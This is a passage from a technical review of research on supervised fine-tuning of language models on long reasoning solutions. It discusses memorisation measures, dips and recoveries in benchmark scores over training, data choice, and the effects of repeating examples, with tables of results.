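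A different score avoids the fitted threshold. *Logic-RL* (2025) defines it as

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \cdot (1 - \text{CR})$$

where Acc is accuracy on the training puzzles and CR, the consistency ratio, compares the number solved after a small change with the number solved before it. If a model solves 90 per cent of the training puzzles and the ratio is two-thirds, its score is 0.3. The length of the solutions doesn't matter, but someone has to alter each problem without making it harder and work out the new answer. A program can do that for logic puzzles much more easily than for competition maths.

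### Long chains of thought

No published study appears to have calculated pre-memorization train accuracy on long chains of thought. Yu and colleagues cover the debate over memorisation and generalisation in reasoning SFT in their October 2026 survey, but do not discuss the measure. Much of that debate also began with experiments on short solutions. The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) became a slogan, but Ren and colleagues point out that the paper's experiments did not use long chains of thought.

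The measure probably would not carry over unchanged to long solutions. Perplexity is an average per token, so at the same threshold, a longer solution is less likely to be reproduced exactly. At a perplexity of 1.02, a model has about a 14 per cent chance of writing a 100-token solution word for word. For a solution of 6,094 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's maths data, the chance is about 1 in 10^52. "Memorised" would then have to mean something looser than an exact copy, such as following the same steps, or *p* would have to be extremely close to 1.

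The source of the solutions also matters. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares training on long solutions from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Training on the DeepSeek solutions gave a much lower training loss but worse results on reasoning tests. Since perplexity is calculated from the loss, a single threshold might label far more of one teacher's solutions as memorised just because their text is easier to predict. Researchers would probably need to fit *p* separately for each teacher.

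Adding opening words may also be too easy a test for a model that checks its own work. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning traces made it more robust to three kinds of tampering with its chain of thought. Such a model might recover from an unexpected "First" even if it had memorised the solution. A better test might be to change the numbers in the problem, so that reciting the old solution gives a wrong answer.

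The compute required is another obstacle. Generating four 6,000-token responses to each of the 20,480 problems in Ren and colleagues' dataset would take about 490 million tokens per checkpoint. A random subset of 500 problems would need only 12 million and should be enough to estimate the average, but it would not identify every fragile problem in the training set.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* that test scores rose until models could predict almost every training token. This is the closest evidence on long solutions, but they did not record whether the models could already solve the training problems in their own way before that point. It is therefore unknown whether Kang and colleagues' measure would have predicted the gains.

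## How scores rise and fall over a long run

Training on long solutions often makes a model worse before it makes it better. Ren and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight passes over their 20,480 maths solutions. A quarter of the way through the first pass, the model scored lower on MATH-500 than before training. By the end of that pass, it was much better at maths than the base model but still worse at following instructions. After all eight passes, it beat the base model on all nine of their tests of reasoning and general ability, although it was also less likely to refuse harmful requests. Conclusions about reasoning fine-tuning can therefore depend on when training stopped.

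### One run, checkpoint by checkpoint

Each update used a batch of 256 solutions, so one epoch took 80 updates and the whole run took 640. The learning rate climbed for the first 64 updates, a phase called warm-up, and then fell gradually towards zero. The table shows averages over three runs with different random seeds. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests. A separate model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scores each reply on a scale with no fixed maximum.

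| Updates | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 0.53 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 42.1 | 59.4 | 0.68 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | −1.94 | 22,700 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | −0.30 | 7,300 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 1.03 | 6,100 |
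| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 1.32 | 5,400 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 1.49 | 5,300 |

(The paper's main results give the base model 44.1 on GPQA instead of 41.8, which makes little difference here.)

Scores were lowest around update 20, though the exact point is uncertain because the neighbouring checkpoints are at updates 10 and 40. The programming score fell by more than half, GPQA fell close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and IFEval fell 29 points. Maths and programming had passed their starting levels by update 40 and GPQA by update 80, but IFEval did not pass its starting level until between updates 160 and 320.

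At update 20, the model was failing MATH-500 problems it used to solve, but its AIME score had already risen from 14.7 to 24.3. Long exploration may start helping on hard problems before it stops hurting on easy ones. That would agree with a result Yu and colleagues cite in their survey, in which accuracy peaks at an intermediate solution length, which is longer for harder tasks.

Ren and colleagues also trained a model for a single epoch, with the learning rate falling to zero by the end, as Huan and colleagues (2025) had done. This model scored 90.5 on MATH-500, but 54.3 on IFEval and 0.42 on AlpacaEval, both below the base model's scores. The common view that SFT on maths improves maths and little else comes from results like these.

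Training at a fifth of the default learning rate made the dip in instruction following worse. The IFEval score was 40.5 after one epoch and 41.6 after two, while MATH-500 rose to 88.9. Responses to the IFEval prompts still averaged 20,600 tokens after two epochs, when the runs ended with instruction following still in the dip.

### Why the scores dip

Much of the dip seems to come from answers that reached the token limit before finishing. At update 20, answers to MATH-500 problems averaged 22,700 tokens, against a limit of 32,768. The model was evidently still solving most of the problems, but with very long answers. Even if every wrong answer had run to the limit, the correct ones would still have averaged about 18,000 tokens, more than three times the length of an average answer at the end of the run.

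Responses on IFEval averaged 28,300 tokens, so most must have come close to the limit or reached it. Before scoring, Ren and colleagues removed everything up to the marker that ends the model's thinking, so a response that ran out of tokens before that marker had no final reply to check. At update 20, the model may have kept much of its ability to follow instructions but run out of tokens before it could reply. Counting the responses that hit the limit would show how much of the loss this explains.

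The order of events fits how updates spread. All the training solutions are long, whereas knowing when to stop depends more on the problem, and the end marker is only one of very many terms in the loss. When Ren and colleagues removed the exploratory part of each solution, the IFEval score was already 66.8 by update 40, compared with 46.2 for the matching run on full solutions. The shorter-solution run has no checkpoint at update 20, however.

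The learning rate also affects when the dip occurs. Two longer runs had the same peak rate as the default run but took twice as many updates to reach it. At update 20 their MATH-500 answers averaged under 2,500 tokens, and the surge in length appeared only at update 40. Another run doubled both the peak rate and the warm-up, so its learning rate over the first 20 updates was the same as in the default run. Its answers at update 20 averaged 22,600 tokens, almost exactly the default figure, and its reasoning scores were similar. The dip therefore seems to depend more on the total size of the updates than on the number of examples the model has seen.

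In the two runs with the slower warm-up, MATH-500 scores were never more than half a point below their starting level at the checkpoints, but IFEval scores still dropped to about 40. A slower warm-up may therefore prevent most of the damage to reasoning but not the damage to instruction following. However, MATH-500 scores could have dipped briefly between checkpoints.

### More solutions instead of more passes

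Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, had found a similar fall and recovery by varying the amount of data. They fine-tuned nine instruct models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then averaged each model's accuracy over three maths tests.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 50 to 45 per cent after training on 8,000 solutions. With 16,000 it scored well above its starting point, and with 32,000 it reached 66 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter version needed 32,000 solutions to get slightly above its starting score. The smallest models never got back to theirs. Qwen2.5-0.5B started at 14 per cent and ended at 11, even with all 220,000 solutions. Gemma-3-1B started at 24 per cent, fell to about 6 with 8,000 solutions, and climbed back only to 15.

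Each of these figures comes from a separate, completed run, so they don't show how one model changed over time. A larger dataset also usually means more updates, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused the recovery. Ren and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and still saw a recovery, so more updates on the same problems can be enough.

Luo and colleagues explain the fall this way. Models first copy the most visible features of the solutions, especially remarks that reconsider earlier work. Training on only 8,000 solutions raised the share of the Qwen models' responses containing such remarks from under 5 per cent to about 75 per cent. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, these responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Longer responses then give errors more chances to build up. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake,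 it has an 82 per cent chance of getting all of 20 steps right and a 37 per cent chance of getting all of 100 right.

To test the second step, the researchers wrote 400 arithmetic problems that each had 5 to 15 operations and needed hardly any mathematical knowledge. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 8,000 solutions, its accuracy dropped by 30 per cent and its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Some models repeated "wait" and restated the same equations while making the same mistakes.

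This supports the explanation, but length cannot be the whole cause. By the end of the 640-update run, Qwen3-14B's MATH-500 answers were almost five times as long as the base model's, and far more of them were correct. Extra steps do harm mainly when a model cannot catch its own errors. Long responses can also lower scores because Luo and colleagues stopped generation at 16,384 tokens, and a response that had not reached an answer by then would count as wrong.

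### Response length and checking

Ren and colleagues propose response length as a rough sign of how far training has progressed, because answers were very long when scores were lowest and shortened as scores recovered. Length is easy to measure and needs no answer key. On one geometry problem, for example, the model at update 40 derived an equation it could not solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens without trying another method. At update 640, it made an arithmetic mistake but then solved the problem a second way, detected that the results disagreed, and found and corrected the mistake.

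They looked for the same change across whole tests by counting phrases. "Wait", "actually" and "let me recalculate" counted as backtracking, and phrases like "verify" and "double-check" as self-checking. The figures below are counts per 1,000 tokens on GPQA.

| Updates | Backtracking, correct answers | Backtracking, wrong answers | Checking, correct answers | Checking, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
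| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 12.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 14.7 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 160 | 8.4 | 20.4 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| 640 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Early in the run, wrong answers contained a lot of backtracking but little checking. Later the model backtracked less, and the difference between right and wrong answers almost disappeared. On programming problems, correct answers also contained more checking for most of the run.

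These counts are only suggestive, because a phrase such as "let me verify" doesn't show that any verification followed, and the model may find it easier to check its work on problems that are already easy for it. Backtracking also doesn't explain the bottom of the dip in every subject. In programming, wrong answers averaged less than one backtracking phrase per 1,000 tokens at update 20, and backtracking surged at update 40, when the score had already recovered.

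Answer length also has to be considered separately for each kind of task. In that run, programming answers were longest at update 40, after scores had passed their lowest point. When Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on 20,480 long programming solutions, maths scores were lowest at update 20 and had recovered by update 40. The score on LiveCodeBench, now the in-domain test, didn't reach its low of 16.2 until update 40, when answers averaged 29,300 tokens, and it finished at 66.9.

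### When training goes on too long

Ren and colleagues compared the default schedule with three longer ones to find out when further training starts to do harm, again using Qwen3-14B-Base and the same maths solutions. The table gives the final scores from one run of each schedule.

| Schedule | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 epochs, default rate, falling | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 5,300 |
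| 16 epochs, default rate, falling | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 | 5,400 |
| 16 epochs, default rate, held constant | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 6,000 |
| 16 epochs, double rate, held constant | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 9,000 |

Doubling the number of epochs did not harm reasoning as long as the learning rate fell during training. Holding the default rate constant also did little harm to reasoning, but the IFEval score dropped from 67.0 at update 800 to about 61 over the last four epochs. A drop in instruction following may therefore be an earlier warning sign than a drop in maths. With the rate both doubled and held constant, the model scored highest on most tests at around update 320 and then got worse on nearly every test. Its AIME score fell from 56.7 to 37.0, but its MATH-500 score fell only from a peak of 93.7 to 90.7, so someone tracking only MATH-500 could have missed most of the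 decline.

Answers also grew longer again as this last run deteriorated, which Ren and colleagues treat as a symptom of overfitting. But at update 1,120, MATH-500 answers averaged 4,900 tokens, the shortest since the initial dip, even though the LiveCodeBench score had fallen from its earlier peak of 51.3 to 34.8. A rebound in length is a good reason to test a checkpoint, but short answers don't mean that the checkpoint performs well.

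With sensible settings, stopping too early was a greater risk for this model and dataset than training too long. The evidence comes from one model, with a single run per schedule, so it can't establish a safe number of epochs for other setups.

### Smaller and weaker models

Ren and colleagues gave four sizes of Qwen3 base model the same training. Each cell below shows the starting score, the lowest score at any checkpoint, and the final score.

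| Parameters | MATH-500 | GPQA | IFEval | Final tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58.9, 42.9, 56.2 | 14.3, 6.2, 9.4 | 35.0, 29.5, 33.7 | 16,800 |
| 4 billion | 70.8, 62.9, 86.2 | 14.6, 14.6, 37.9 | 49.2, 33.0, 47.7 | 7,600 |
| 8 billion | 76.8, 44.4, 90.1 | 37.5, 27.1, 48.5 | 54.8, 42.1, 56.6 | 6,600 |
| 14 billion | 77.8, 68.2, 95.1 | 41.8, 28.3, 63.3 | 64.2, 36.1, 68.9 | 5,300 |

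The smallest model never fully recovered from the dip. After 640 updates, its answers to maths problems were still three times as long as the largest model's, and its scores had not improved on any of these tests. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the token limit.

Guessing at random on GPQA would score about 25 per cent, so models that scored lower must often have failed to give a usable answer. Part of the 4-billion-parameter model's rise from 14.6 to 37.9 per cent probably comes from learning to finish its response and give its choice in the required format, rather than from getting better at science.

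The pattern is much weaker on IFEval than on maths. The largest model's scores at a given checkpoint typically varied by one or two points between seeds. Given that variation, the three smaller models ended roughly where they began, and only the 14-billion-parameter model made a convincing gain.

Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the smallest and largest trained models gave to the tokens in 11 long training solutions, to see what the small model had failed to learn. The larger model gave a higher probability to 89 per cent of the tokens. Words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait" were prominent among the tokens with the largest differences. They conclude that the small model had learned to calculate but not when to try a different approach. This is plausible, given how it behaved on the number theory problem, but they ranked the words by how often they occurred,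 which favours words that are common in these solutions anyway.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of capability. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than any of the Qwen3 models here, but it started with a lower MATH-500 score than the smallest of them. Training improved its maths but lowered its IFEval score from 51.1 to 46.9. When it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems instead, its IFEval score finished where it started, at 51.1.

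IBM's Granite-4.1-8B is a stronger counter-example. Its MATH-500 score fell from 74.5 to 20.1 and then rose to 92.9, and it also ended well above where it started on programming and science. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 55.2 to 26.5 and recovered only to 42.3. Among reasonably capable models, reasoning scores seem to recover often, but instruction-following scores recover much less reliably.

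### Two accounts in which other abilities keep falling

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, also describe responses that lengthen and then shorten during training. They borrow a four-stage theory of how people acquire skills. In the first stage, a model starts to write out reasoning without getting more answers right. Accuracy and length then rise together, both level off, and finally the reasoning shrinks while accuracy on the task holds steady. However, scores on tasks outside the training data fall rapidly from about the point where reasoning starts to shrink.

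This is almost the reverse of what happened to Qwen3-14B, which scored worst when its responses were longest and improved on other tasks as they shortened. The training method probably explains much of the difference. Singh and colleagues used RL on grade-school maths and multiple-choice questions, and rewarded only the final answer. That reward doesn't stop a model from dropping its reasoning once it can answer without it. SFT on long solutions keeps training the model to write out the steps, so its reasoning can get shorter but is unlikely to disappear. A fall in response length therefore does not necessarily mean the same thing under RL as under SFT. The evidence from Singh and colleagues is also limited, because it is mainly pooled curves and the paper names different models in its set-up and its results.

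The more direct challenge comes from *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025). In its main task, a model sees four playing cards and must combine their numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test. With the cards 1, 3, king and 6, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) in training and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 in the test.

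Accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and at checkpoint 120 of 800 for Qwen-2.5-7B, then declined while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. In one run, the in-domain score rose from 25 to 76 per cent between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, while the out-of-domain score fell from 16 to 5 per cent. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports the same early peak.

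Jin and colleagues call this forgetting and distinguish it from overfitting, in which a model gets worse on new examples of the task it trained on. They also noticed that the out-of-domain loss began to rise at about checkpoint 50, well before accuracy peaked. The model increasingly misread the face cards by applying the old rule, but when it read them correctly, it was increasingly likely to find a valid formula. For a while, the better arithmetic outweighed the misreadings, so accuracy kept rising.

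The task explains why the score did not recover. Every training example with a king teaches the model to write 10, which is wrong in the test, so further training strengthens the habit that causes the errors. Maths solutions rarely conflict with GPQA questions in this way. The card game's answers are also only a few lines long, so the model has no exploration to learn and no long responses to bring under control. The game's test set has only 234 problems, and picking the best of many checkpoints exaggerates any peak, but the fall from 16 to 5 is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

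Jin and colleagues ran a second experiment that is much closer to the one by Ren and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on long maths solutions from Open-R1, an open project to reproduce DeepSeek's model, and tested it on IFEval with loose scoring.

| Checkpoint | IFEval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.2 |
| 200 | 51.8 |
| 600 | 47.3 |
| 1,400 | 44.5 |
| 1,800 | 42.9 |
| 2,400 | 39.4 |

The best score came before any training, so there was no early peak, and the score did not recover later. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 61.4 to 52.1 by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

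These models had barely improved at maths, though. Averaged over six maths tests, the larger model's single-attempt accuracy rose only from 36.5 to 37.8 per cent, and the smaller model's fell from 26.7 to 25.7 per cent by checkpoint 600. By contrast, when Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, its MATH-500 score rose from 66.7 to 84.7. Jin and colleagues give a learning rate of 10^-6 for their SFT, a fiftieth of the default rate in the Qwen3 runs. If they also used it for these models, the learning rate summed over 2,400 updates would be less than a tenth of the sum for the 640-update run. Their models may have been in the same position as Qwen3-14B at the reduced rate, which was also still near 40 on IFEval after two epochs.

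More training would probably not have fully restored the smaller model's instruction following. In the full-strength runs by Ren and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Base fell from 37.0 to 26.4 on IFEval and recovered only to 31.3, while the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 41.1 to 29.3 and recovered to 40.2. The two groups agree that models of this size follow instructions no better at the end of training than at the start. They disagree about whether instruction following is still declining when training stops. A run on the Open-R1 solutions at the higher learning rate would test this directly.

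## Which training solutions help, and how often to repeat them

The solutions a model imitates can matter more than how long it trains. When Ren and colleagues kept the eight-epoch schedule fixed and changed only the data, Qwen3-14B's final AIME score ranged from 14 to 66 per cent.

### Four sets of solutions

Each dataset in this comparison has about 20,000 examples. One contains the long maths solutions by Qwen3-32B from the runs described above. To make the "summaries" set, Ren and colleagues deleted the teacher's thinking, which left a short step-by-step solution and the answer. The "human" set pairs the same questions with solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, which are usually short and sometimes leave out steps.

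The fourth set replaces the maths problems with Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 49, a player might try 25 × 4 − 6, get 94, and then find 25 + 4 × 6. Qwen3-32B wrote long solutions to these puzzles too. The solutions contain plenty of trial and error but no algebra or geometry.

The table shows the final scores for Qwen3-14B.

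| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 1,100 |
| Long solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 5,300 |
| Summaries | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 | 800 |
| Human | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 | 600 |
| Countdown | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 2,300 |

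Without the exploration, nearly all of the gain on the AIME disappeared. But the model trained on summaries followed instructions better, scoring 71.7 on IFEval against 68.9 for the model trained on long solutions. That difference is small for a single run, though it was larger for two other models. Qwen3-8B scored 63.7 after training on summaries and 56.6 after training on long solutions, and InternLM2.5-20B scored 52.6 and 46.9, respectively.

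Training on summaries also raised all three models above their starting IFEval scores, although the data contained only maths. One likely reason is that base models have had little training in answering a request and then stopping. Qwen3-14B's responses to the IFEval prompts averaged 3,700 tokens before training and about 600 afterwards.

The benefit of exploration outside maths depended on the model. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-14B scored 15 points higher when trained on long solutions than on summaries, but Qwen3-8B did no better (31.0 with long solutions, 31.8 with summaries). Long solutions also contain far more tokens per update, and the resulting model writes over six times as much before it answers a MATH-500 problem, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

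After training on the human solutions, Qwen3-14B lost 17 points on programming and 11 on instruction following, and did not improve at maths. The questions were the same as in the summaries set, so the solutions must have caused the losses. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions, but these were also written by people, whereas a language model wrote the summaries. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which solutions paraphrased by a language model, some of them with errors, worked better than ones people had constructed. A model may learn more easily from text that resembles its own. Either way, experiments that use NuminaMath solutions can make SFT look worse at generalising than it is.

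### What transfers from Countdown

Training on Countdown raised Qwen3-14B's AIME score by 27 points, whereas training on summaries of real maths solutions raised it by only 2. Most of the improvement came early. By update 80 of 640, the model had reached 90.9 on MATH-500 and 37.7 on the AIME. The rest of the run then added 0.6 points on MATH-500 and 4.0 on the AIME.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned from the game to try something, check it, and go back if it fails. A model needs some mathematical knowledge already to use that procedure on competition maths. This would explain why InternLM2.5-20B, which started much lower, barely improved on MATH-500 (from 53.7 to 54.5) and why Qwen3-1.7B got slightly worse, while Qwen3-4B gained 13 points on MATH-500 and 10 on the AIME.

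Instruction following did not benefit from Countdown. IFEval scores fell in all five models, by between 2.5 points (Qwen3-8B) and 11.5 points (InternLM2.5-20B).

### Structure and correctness

If procedure matters more than mathematical content, mistakes in the content should do little harm. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering long solutions before training on them. Training on solutions with wrong answers or deleted reasoning keywords made little difference, but the structure of the solution, meaning how its steps fit together, was critical.

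Kopiczko and colleagues obtained a similar result with solutions that had wrong answers. They had Qwen3-8B solve maths problems, then trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on either 400 solutions with correct final answers or 400 with incorrect ones.

| Training solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 37.3 | 34.2 | 23.4 |
| Wrong final answer | 40.0 | 33.3 | 29.3 |

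They suggest that the wrong solutions helped because their problems were harder. If so, the two sets differed in their problems as well as in their correctness, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of correctness. A solution with a wrong answer may also contain thousands of tokens of correct reasoning and only one mistake.

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared training on checked and unchecked answers as part of OpenThoughts, a project to build open reasoning datasets. They generated 63,200 answers to maths questions and kept half. A model trained on a random half averaged 41.6 per cent over eight tests, and one trained on answers selected by GPT verification averaged 40.0. None of their other filters gave a significant improvement either, so they left answer filtering out of the final recipe.

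The content of the steps can still matter. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the reasoning for 22,571 Polish problems in three other styles, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. One version was a summary, another was much longer, and the third used childlike language that kept the train of thought but replaced details and calculations with vague filler. They fine-tuned two Polish instruct models on each version and tested them on held-out problems of the same kind.

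| Reasoning style | Average reasoning tokens | PLLuM-8B | Bielik-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 31.6 | 62.4 |
| Original | 2,600 | 37.4 | 67.1 |
| Summarised | 400 | 35.2 | 52.9 |
| Childlike | 3,700 | 30.5 | 49.7 |
| Lengthened | 9,900 | 30.9 | 70.1 |

Bielik-11B lost almost 13 points after training on the childlike version, even though that version preserved the order of the reasoning. A solution with errors can apparently still be useful, but it probably has to show actual working. The childlike text was also the least predictable of the four, as estimated by a separate model, so its odd style may account for some of the loss.

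Lengthening the reasoning helped the 11-billion-parameter model but hurt the smaller one, whose average score across all six tests fell from 49.4 to 34.9. The models also differed in pretraining, so size may not be the cause. Still, this is another reason not to assume that the longest available solutions are best for every student model.

### Small curated sets and large ones

In early 2025, two datasets, LIMO and s1, made it seem that reasoning fine-tuning needed very little data. Each has roughly 1,000 hard, carefully chosen problems with long solutions. Yu and colleagues conclude in their survey that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to improve reasoning substantially, and cite one extreme case that used ten.

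In over 1,000 controlled experiments, Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different datasets and found that scores generally rose as the datasets grew from 316 examples to 31,600. They then built a set of 1.2 million examples, and training on it brought the model to 69.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 53.3 per cent on AIME 2025. The same model also scored higher when trained on their data than on LIMO or s1.1, a version of s1.

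Careful selection still made a large difference. With 31,600 examples from each source, the best source of programming questions led to an average score 17 points higher than the worst. Using the two best sources worked better than mixing 16 (41.3 against 36.4), and choosing questions that were hard or drew long responses added 4 to 6 points in maths and programming. The choice of teacher model also mattered. Student models learned more from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored 23 points higher on one of the science tests.

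So the success of small sets is good evidence for choosing data carefully, but not for stopping at 1,000 examples. A small set can be enough to get a capable model to reason at length, but further examples keep raising its scores.

Guha and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, so their 1.2 million examples can include only about 75,000 different questions. For science, collecting 16 answers each to fewer questions worked about as well as collecting one answer each to more. Repeating a question evidently did no harm when the solutions varied. Kopiczko and colleagues went further and repeated the same solutions word for word.

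### Repeating the same solutions

Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the update budget, the total number of updates in a run, to separate the effect of repetition from that of extra updates. Each update used one example, so the budget equals the number of distinct examples multiplied by the number of epochs. A budget of 51,200 updates allows one pass over 51,200 examples or 32 passes over 1,600.

The examples came from the training data for Olmo 3, an open model. They cover maths, programming, precise instruction following and general conversation, all with long chains of thought. Each run started from a base model and had its own complete learning-rate schedule. The table gives average accuracy over GPQA and two years of the AIME, with token accuracy in brackets. Token accuracy is the share of training tokens that match the model's top prediction.

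| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

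Olmo3-7B averaged 39 per cent after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples and 17 per cent after one epoch on 51,200, with the same number of updates in both cases. The single epoch scored lower despite a slight advantage, since the researchers chose each model's learning rate by what worked best for one pass over the full set.

They propose token accuracy as a signal for when to stop adding epochs. It takes almost no extra work to measure, and Olmo3-7B's score levelled off as its token accuracy approached 100 per cent. The signal is less precise for the Qwen models, whose scores peaked at a token accuracy of 96 to 98 per cent and were already falling by the time it reached 100. Token accuracy then stays at 100, so it cannot be used to detect further decline. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 22.9 to 12.4 per cent with no change in its token accuracy.

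Validation loss, the loss on held-out solutions, would have been as misleading here as it was for Cobbe and colleagues. It rose substantially as Olmo3-7B trained for more epochs, even though test scores improved. The model also became more confident in its predictions.

Kopiczko and colleagues also checked for forgetting with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Training for many epochs on 200 examples lowered the model's MMLU score less than training for one epoch on larger sets. They call repetition a "strictly better tradeoff", which goes beyond this evidence. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the model did not have to write anything. They reported no test of instruction following, and a model could keep its knowledge while losing the ability to stay within a word limit.

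### How much of the gain is learning to finish

Olmo3-7B finished only 24 per cent of its responses within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, but 89 per cent after 32 epochs. Learning to finish could therefore have raised its score considerably by itself.

Kopiczko and colleagues give a breakdown for GPQA, with four responses to each of 198 questions.

| Epochs | Finished | Correct, all responses | Correct, finished responses |
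|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 61.6 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| 16 | 98.6 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

(Their main results give lower overall GPQA scores for the same settings, 11.5 per cent after one epoch and 34.0 after 16.)

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished responses did not improve. Finishing more often probably doesn't explain the whole gain on this test, because the finished responses are not a random sample. A model that usually runs out of tokens is most likely to finish on questions that are easy for it. The 16-epoch model finished nearly everything, including the hard questions, and was still right about 41 per cent of the time.

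GPQA questions have four options, so if the one-epoch model had guessed at random whenever it failed to finish, its 548 unfinished responses would have produced about 137 more correct answers, raising its score to 31 per cent. This rough correction would reduce the gap to the 16-epoch model from 27 points to about 9, so roughly two-thirds of the gain can be explained without any improvement in reasoning. The rest could reflect a real improvement. The same correction would barely change the AIME score, because a random guess there has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, and Kopiczko and colleagues give no breakdown for that test. Making the one-epoch model give its best answer when its tokens run out would be more informative.

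Kopiczko and colleagues leave open why repetition helps a model finish its solutions. Repetition doesn't increase the number of end markers a model trains on. Each solution has one, so every run with this budget trained on 51,200, whether the solutions were new or repeated. Confidence may play a part, since a model that has learned a few solutions thoroughly may digress less while writing its own and so reach a conclusion sooner.

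Learning to finish is still valuable, since an unfinished answer doesn't help the person who asked. But if that is most of the benefit, there may be easier ways to get it than memorising the training set.

### Where repetition helps

Ren and colleagues found a smaller advantage in a separate experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B for 640 updates of 32 examples each, on either 2,500 maths solutions for eight epochs or 20,000 for one epoch. The third row shows their default run, which used 256 examples per update.

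| Distinct examples | Epochs | MATH-500 | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 92.9 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 94.9 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

Repetition improved all five scores. The single-epoch model must have finished at least 93 per cent of its MATH-500 answers, so it did not generally fail to stop, as Olmo3-7B did, though it may still have run out of tokens on harder problems. The default run scored higher still, but it processed eight times as many examples in total. Repetition is therefore a good use of a limited number of updates, but a developer who can train for longer should still seek a larger set of distinct solutions.

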